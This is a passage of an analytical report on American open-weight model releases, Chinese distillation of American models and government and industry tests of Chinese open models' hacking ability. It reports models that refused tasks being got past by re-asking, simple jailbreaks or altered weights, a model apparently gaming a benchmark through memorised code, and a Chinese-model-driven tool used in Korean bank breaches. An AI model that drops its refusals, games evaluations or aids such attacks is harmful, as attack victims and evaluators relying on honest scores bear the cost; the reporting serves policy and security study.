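| Google | Further Gemma models | Advertising, cloud services and closed Gemini models |
| Amazon | Its first open-weight model (announced by early December 2026) | Retail and cloud services |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was starting to gain users by July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. In October, PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported that the accounting firm EY and the finance company Ramp were adapting Nvidia's models to handle financial documents.

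Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) noted that she was at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, and that her new company's later models might not be open.

Reflection AI made the most direct challenge to the Chinese companies. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024. In early 2026, co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou said he hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" that year (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*). Reflection announced Beam on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October. According to Turing Post, the model has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them per token.

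Reflection AI said that Beam scored about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Forlini (2026) noted in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that GLM-5.2 was by then about three months old and that Z.ai had already replaced it. Reflection acknowledged that Beam was behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 but stressed that it was cheap to run and trained without distillation, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务*, 2026).

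Beam and Inkling 2 Small did less well in an independent comparison by Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reported index scores of 17.7 for Beam, about 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small and 46.5 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. The best closed American models were ahead of Kimi. Reflection reportedly plans a larger model for early 2027.

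Nvidia, Google and Amazon are harder to rank because reports of their releases do not include scores on this index. Google never stopped publishing Gemma, but it designs those models to run on modest hardware and keeps its stronger Gemini models closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss was close to the best Chinese models at first but had fallen behind them in CAISI's December 2025 scores.

Meta, which had made Llama the leading open model family, moved in the opposite direction. It launched its first paid API in July 2026 with a model called Muse Spark 1.1, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*. Meta can still publish weights while charging for hosted access, but the paid API gives it a new reason to keep its best models closed.

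Anthropic has not released a comparable open model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that freely downloadable models with advanced hacking skills were "a serious concern", according to Mint.

Usage figures suggest that the American releases have had a limited effect, but the figures are hard to interpret. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese companies accounted for 73% of tokens and American companies for 19% in the most recent week tracked as of 3 December 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. These figures combine open and closed models, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers. In the wider market for AI apps, American models had 81% of downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

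### Principle or competition

The strongest evidence that OpenAI saw open releases as a way to weaken rivals is an email from October 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek-R1. In it, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before Stability AI or someone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026) quoted it. It does not prove what Altman wanted in 2025.

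OpenAI's choice of what to publish also suggests a commercial motive. The company rated o3 below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity, yet it kept o3 closed and released a weaker model. Safety partly explains this, because publishing o3 would have helped attackers more than gpt-oss did, but o3 was also a product that customers paid for. Still, OpenAI's testing was more thorough than the usual reports of refusal rates, and a company interested only in market share would have had little reason to publish a method that others could use against its next release.

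The other companies mostly profit from openness. Nvidia sells more chips when more people can run capable models, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, an article about the July 2026 open letter supporting open weights. OpenAI signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. Amazon can rent out servers to run open models. Reflection targets companies and governments that want to control their own AI but cannot or will not use Chinese models, so the national-security argument helps create its market. It has agreements to supply models to the US Energy Department and the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal to publish weights fits its long-standing warnings about misuse, and also protects a business that depends on selling access to closed models.

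Competition with China therefore explains the timing of the American releases better than a new belief in openness does. The argument for those releases can still be sound. If the danger is that other countries will come to depend on Chinese models, offering them good American ones is a more direct remedy than a ban. Singapore can only choose an American foundation for its national AI programme if a suitable one exists. But releasing American models does not protect against misuse, because attackers can remove the refusals from those models too.

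The government has extended its preference for American open models to safety testing. In 2026 the Trump administration asked companies for early access to their most powerful models, up to 30 days before release. According to FutureSearch, the White House then exempted American open-weight models from these security reviews. Under the 2023 safety case, open-weight models need review more than closed ones do. The exemption is easier to defend while American open models are as far behind as Beam, but the policy is meant to help them catch up.

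## 2025 to 2026: The claim that Chinese models were built on American ones

In February 2026, six months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was free-riding on American research through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation later that month, and US security agencies accused six in September 2026.

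### How distillation works

Suppose a company has trained a general language model and wants it to get better at fixing software. It writes a million tasks, each describing a bug, and sends them to a stronger model through a hosted service. The stronger model returns about 10,000 tokens of worked solution for each task. The company throws out the solutions that fail and fine-tunes its own model on the rest, adjusting the weights until the model predicts the solutions token by token.

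If the service charges $25 per million tokens, the ten billion tokens of solutions cost $250,000. Paying programmers $50 per solution would cost $50 million. The company also avoids some of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer went through, but it still had to pay the full cost of training the general model it started with.

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a million tasks is the usual scale at this stage, and that writing good prompts is often the hardest part. "Distillation" originally meant only training one model to match the exact probabilities that another assigned to each possible output. Hosted services do not reveal enough for that, so developers train on the text alone. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert called model-written training data arguably the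 most useful tool AI researchers have for improving models day to day.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling another company's model is also lawful if its developer permits it, as DeepSeek did when it invited people to train on R1's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their hosted models to train competing ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* pointed out that Thinking Machines could therefore use answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning Inkling, its American open model, but could not have used Claude's.

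This could now prevent the Pentagon from using Inkling. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a Senate proposal for the next defence act would bar the Pentagon from using models "substantially derived" from those of Moonshot and other Chinese companies, including by distillation. Whether the ban would cover Inkling depends on how the Pentagon interprets "substantially".

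American developers have also broken the rule against distilling closed models. According to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, Elon Musk testified that his AI company had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and called the practice common in the industry. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that American academics and small developers used to worry about the rule, but nobody had taken action against the smaller ones.

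### From suspicion to a government advisory

Shortly after DeepSeek's app topped the App Store in January 2025, OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models. DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

In a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American companies (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

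Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed of the company reports. The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with almost 25,000 accounts.

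Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column of this table applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | When Anthropic reported them | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | 34 to 85 billion |
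| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 | 290 to 720 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3, an American open model, and he thought ten times as much would have been reasonable. He concluded that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, although DeepSeek was the best known of the three companies and Anthropic listed it first.

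Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind finished ones. It said DeepSeek had also asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used an American model to help build the kind of censorship that CAISI had measured in DeepSeek's models the previous autumn.

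The White House took up the complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that distillation let foreign companies offer products that seemed to match American ones on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, a security industry association. That month the State Department told its diplomats to draw attention to the practice abroad, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). On 22 July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model.

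On 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. They described distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' development work rather than a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation.

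China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China's AI development came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (AP, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP. The fullest rebuttal from inside any of the companies came in July, when Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked on X that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

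### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published totals, its reasons for naming each company and an approximation of one prompt, but not the account records. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during MiniMax's campaign, and that other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. These are good reasons for suspicion, but outsiders cannot confirm them.

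In their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models they say each company used and the skills it wanted, but do not show how they know. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had released R1 and V3. The agencies may have been including later DeepSeek models, but they do not say so.

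The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although its open licence meant that Moonshot did nothing improper by training on its outputs. Including it in a list of "malicious" activity makes it harder to know what else they counted.

Their criticism of the $5.6 million figure is fair in principle, but they gave no estimate of the missing cost. Even ten billion tokens at the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1 would have added only $600,000. The omission is much larger if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent to develop the skills. But DeepSeek's figure didn't include its own research costs either.

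Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which is evidence anyone can check. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, although Claude's answers also circulate on the web. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, pointed out to a House committee that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1 (Mahmood, 2026). DeepSeek's admission does not establish that the data came from OpenAI.

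The large Chinese developers very likely distilled American models against the owners' terms. Several American companies have separately accused them of it, and the method is cheap, useful and common. The public evidence is much weaker for the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these developers' work. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but those show only that the companies thought distillation was worth the effort. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi wrote that he thought Moonshot would distil Claude even if doing so helped only a little.

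### Whether copying makes a model dangerous

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use protect their businesses, and breaking them does not by itself make a model less safe to run. It may not be theft either. Shen reported that researchers who criticised Kratsios pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. According to Osmonbekov (2026), American export controls did not cover large-scale distillation as of June 2026. Using fraudulent accounts is a more serious charge, but it also concerns how a company got its data.

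Anthropic connected copying to national security by arguing that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, so dangerous skills could spread without them. Kratsios went further in his April memo, claiming that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove security protocols.

Anthropic is right that Claude's safeguards do not automatically carry over to models trained on its outputs. Claude's filters run on Anthropic's servers, and training another model on a million solved coding problems will not teach it to refuse questions about pathogens. But a model trained without the outputs of American models does not have Claude's safeguards either. In both cases, the developer decides how much safety training to add.

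Distillation might increase the danger by giving a Chinese model powerful skills sooner. Claude's safeguards offer some protection, because if Claude refuses to help with an attack, its answers contain no examples of the attack to copy. Zvi relayed one person's suggestion that this might explain why some early users found K3 surprisingly weak at hacking, though the same person thought it more likely that open-weight models were worse at reasoning. But a model that learns to program well from Claude still learns much of what hacking requires. The harm would fall on the victims of attacks, whether or not they used a Chinese model.

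Anthropic also cited distillation in defense of chip controls. It argued that Chinese progress seemed to prove the controls had failed only because people did not see how much of it came from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Lambert's account of the economics partly weakens this defense, because a company short of chips can get around the shortage by paying for answers produced on someone else's chips. Both accounts could be true, since a company needs fewer chips to train on answers it has bought than to produce them itself.

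### How much of the gap it closes

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in frontier models and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By that estimate, distillation had halved the lead. The estimate is difficult to test because nobody can examine the models that Chinese companies would have built without distillation.

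The main argument for a smaller effect is that much of a reasoning model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts), as it did with R1, and the attempts have to be the model's own. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mainly help a model get started, so that some of its early attempts succeed. A model can learn without them, as R1-Zero did.

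R1-Zero is imperfect evidence because DeepSeek built it on V3, which the agencies say also learned from American models. The Zyphra researcher also doubts that any company can now remove every trace of model-written reasoning from its training text. Anthropic's report that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers suggests that American models played a role in reinforcement learning itself. Lambert thinks that role is small, because the number of exchanges was tiny and the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders throughout training. He expects distillation's share of a model's final performance to keep shrinking. Lambert builds open models and Zyphra distils other companies' models, so Lambert and the researcher both have an interest in defending distillation, but their technical argument fits the published methods.

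Kimi K3 became the test case for these arguments. Xian's joke about 15 days overstates the problem for Kratsios. *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing 'industrial distillation' problem* (Nusca, 2026) notes that Anthropic first released Fable in June. The Commerce Department's licence order kept it offline from 12 June to 1 July, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks, including more than two when Fable was unavailable. That is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch but might be long enough to add some Fable answers near the end of training. Lambert thought Fable had probably made no difference to K3. Zvi thought K3 had learned from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". The agencies later said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3, but did not say when.

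Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). OpenAI had a reason to agree with Kratsios, but its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

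Zvi estimated that K3 was about six months behind the best closed models overall. He thought it lagged further in initial training and less in the later stages, partly because of distillation. One would expect this pattern if distillation speeds up fine-tuning but cannot replace the expensive initial training.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion in September, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, Chinese models threaten American leadership much less than the advisory implies. But a model can surpass the one it was distilled from. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to how well Anthropic distilled Opus into Sonnet.

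Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies, because large ones such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write worked examples, as American companies do through suppliers such as Scale and Mercor. The Zyphra researcher suspects that Chinese companies distil mainly because it is cheaper and less trouble.

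American companies are now trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that new defences had reduced the reasoning text outsiders could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, but had also lost it some revenue and disrupted legitimate customers. If other American providers adopt similar defences and Chinese models stay six to nine months behind American ones through 2027, distillation will have mattered less than Chhabra thinks.

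The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and companies can do so without telling the account holder, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation could get worse answers without knowing why.

### The American companies' own training data

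American companies also train on material whose owners never gave permission. OpenAI asked the White House to protect this practice as fair use, and Lehane also promoted the request in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. A novelist whose book helped train GPT-4o might reasonably ask why that is fair use if training on GPT-4o's outputs is theft.

OpenAI can argue that its position differs legally from a novelist's, because customers of its hosted service agree not to train competing models on its answers, while a novelist's readers sign no contract about what they may learn from her book. But the novelist has a copyright in her book, and OpenAI probably has none in its model's answers. American companies are asking for a broad exception to copyright for their own copying and strict enforcement of their terms against others who copy them.

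The inconsistency weakens the claim that distillation is an offence particular to Chinese companies, though it does not excuse fraudulent accounts or make Anthropic's evidence wrong. xAI is in the most awkward position, because Mahmood listed it among the American companies accusing Chinese rivals of distilling their models, and Musk has admitted under oath that xAI distilled OpenAI's.

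## 2026: How much do Chinese open-weight models help attackers?

A Chinese model may have gained its skills through distillation, but that does not change the harm an attack does to its victim. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek scored well behind GPT-5 on a set of hacking challenges. Chinese models then improved quickly, and during 2026 government testers, security firms and AI companies measured how well the models could hack.

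Other kinds of misuse have far fewer public measurements. In July 2026, CAISI reported that the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Like Anthropic's 2025 finding about R1, this result concerns refusals and doesn't show how much the model knows.

### Four to seven months behind

In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro with earlier closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight require more than ten years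 in the field.

GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

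AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. It trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls halfway through a network, the testers cannot tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The simulated networks also have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly stronger than the results suggest.

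The models differed much more in price than in skill. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals get similar abilities without the safeguards. It cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the very large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

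### Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, British and American government testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The assessment used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models must turn each flaw into a working attack, known as an exploit, and they earn credit for partial progress.

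Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so a criminal with an ordinary account would get much less out of them than the testers did. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

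On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.

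One success in ten attempts is not very reassuring when attackers can easily try again. But the simulation leaves out the chance a real company would have to notice the nine failures. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern. K3 kept going through long attacks much better than GLM-5.2, but had no verified successes on the firm's harder set of problems.

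### GLM-5.3 and the two Mythos models

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

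Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding flaws in code but well behind at turning them into attacks. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

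Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and reported that both were strong at building complete attacks without human help. Irregular followed in October with 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once.

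| Test and tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks in 410 attempts (Anthropic) | 50 (12%) | 56 (14%), Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's own exploit test, 100 tasks | 4% | 6%, Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym, finding and confirming flaws (Z.ai) | 84.5% | 83.8%, Mythos 5 |
| ExploitBench, score with partial credit (Z.ai) | 54.4% | 78.0%, Mythos 5 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours (Z.ai) | 130 | 247, Mythos 5 |
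| Multi-stage attacks (Irregular) | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10, GPT-6 Astra, on a different set |

Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as "comparable" to Mythos Preview is consistent with CAISI's finding that it was "four months behind". Mythos Preview dates from April 2026 and GLM-5.3 from August, so matching Mythos Preview put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. By August the closed models had improved, and GLM-5.3 was clearly behind Mythos 5. Press reports made this harder to follow. For example, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times gave the 14% figure for "Mythos", which readers could easily take to mean Mythos 5.

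The two ExploitBench rows also show different measures. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, while Z.ai reported the benchmark's overall score, on which K3 had reached 32.2% without completing an attack. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance.

Anthropic sells a rival product, so it had an interest in finding a free one dangerous. But Z.ai's own numbers and CAISI's assessment support the finding about GLM-5.3's skill. On Anthropic's internal exploit test, GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash all scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.3 was therefore a real advance for open models.

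Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Tom's Hardware noted that the published model refused about as often as Anthropic's models did, but refused only 6% of requests after the researchers altered its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

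Irregular found that GLM-5.3 often relied on memory in a test where it had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original version can spot what has changed, but that doesn't help it find a flaw that was there from the start, which is a reason to discount some scores. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects tests of both open and closed models.

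### Newer results

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November, gave a longer estimate. GLM-5.3 was again the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks, but it only matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI's estimate of four months and Epoch's of six to seven come from different sets of tests, and neither is precise enough to settle how long the lag is. The House Homeland Security Committee was too confident when it concluded that month that the assumption of a six-month lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity.

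Two other November tests covered more ordinary attacks, and in these the gap was much smaller. The testing company Vals ran models against two simulated corporate networks. DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

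The Israeli firm A Security built web applications with planted flaws and realistic defences, which no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, the same as the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison included no Claude model. V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. These figures leave out some of the cost of a full scan.

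V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's exploit test and came first on A Security's. Breaking into Chrome is among the hardest hacking tasks, and a criminal who wants customer records rarely needs to do it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that most cybercrime is not held back by any one difficult task. On this view, a privately run model that is fairly good at every stage of an attack could change cybercrime more than a much more capable model that few people can use. The lag behind the best closed models indicates when the hardest attacks will become widely available, but it is a poor guide to common attacks.

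### The South Korean bank breaches

Between late September and early October 2026, one or more attackers broke into several South Korean financial companies. The breaches affected more than 68,000 people, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 of them and Shinhan Bank about 25,000. At Shinhan, the stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

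The attackers did not reach the banks' core systems. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, one bank lost data through a service brokers use to check the progress of loans, and another through a system for employees' phones.

Investigators know an unusual amount about the tools because someone left the working files on servers that anyone could open. On 7 October CrowdStrike reported that the files included records of AI sessions and settings for ARTEX, a free Chinese program that automates penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses). ARTEX connects to models from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic, and in this campaign it relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, xAI's Grok 4.6, inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts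 to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

There is good evidence that the tool that probably carried out the attacks ran mainly on a Chinese open-weight model. It is less clear how much the model helped. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (The Korea Times, 2026), Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, said that human hackers would have needed weeks or months for a campaign of this size, so the use of AI was highly likely. Mint reported in early October that the authorities had not definitively established that AI carried out the attacks. No published evidence shows whether the attacker would have failed with a different model, and ARTEX would have worked with several.

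The case that open weights helped the attacker is weaker still. The Paypers reported that the attacker probably used V4.1 Flash through a company that resells access to AI models. If so, the attacker didn't need to download the model, and the company running the servers could in principle have noticed the attacks and cut off the account. Openness may have helped if the reseller was hosting its own copy, but nobody has shown that it was. The breaches are better evidence of the risk from cheap models with weak refusals than of the risk from models that nobody can monitor.

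The attacker's identity is also uncertain. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but did not attribute the campaign to a known group. Seoul-based Logpresso found a possible link to a Chinese group that knocks websites offline for paying clients, but said this did not prove who carried out the hacks, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*. Lim warned that the use of a Chinese tool does not mean China was behind the attacks, since anyone can download such tools and models.

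ARTEX's author responded to the misuse by ending public updates and closing the source code, which does nothing about the copies people already have.

### Whether restrictions would slow attackers

GLM-5.3 is useful to criminals because it hacks well and because anyone can download it and remove its refusals. It would be equally useful if its developer, Z.ai, were American. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open model, beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on CAISI's hacking tests in 2025, and Reflection AI says its own American model, Beam, is about level with GLM-5.2 overall. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). If Beam hacks as well as GLM-5.2, they can download Beam too. Yet the White House exempted American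 open-weight models from its security reviews.

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not have affected the attacker in South Korea, who targeted Korean companies, probably through a reseller, and was already breaking the law.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that slowing attackers has some value even if nobody can stop them. They have a reasonable case on hosting. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that running an altered copy at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. Most criminals would have to rent it. A rule requiring American cloud companies to drop the model, or to watch for attacks by customers who use it, would push those criminals towards foreign hosts or smaller models.

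The smaller models can already help attackers do a lot of harm. Anthropic's researchers gave public information about two known Chrome flaws to GLM-5.3-Flash, the lighter version of GLM-5.3, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

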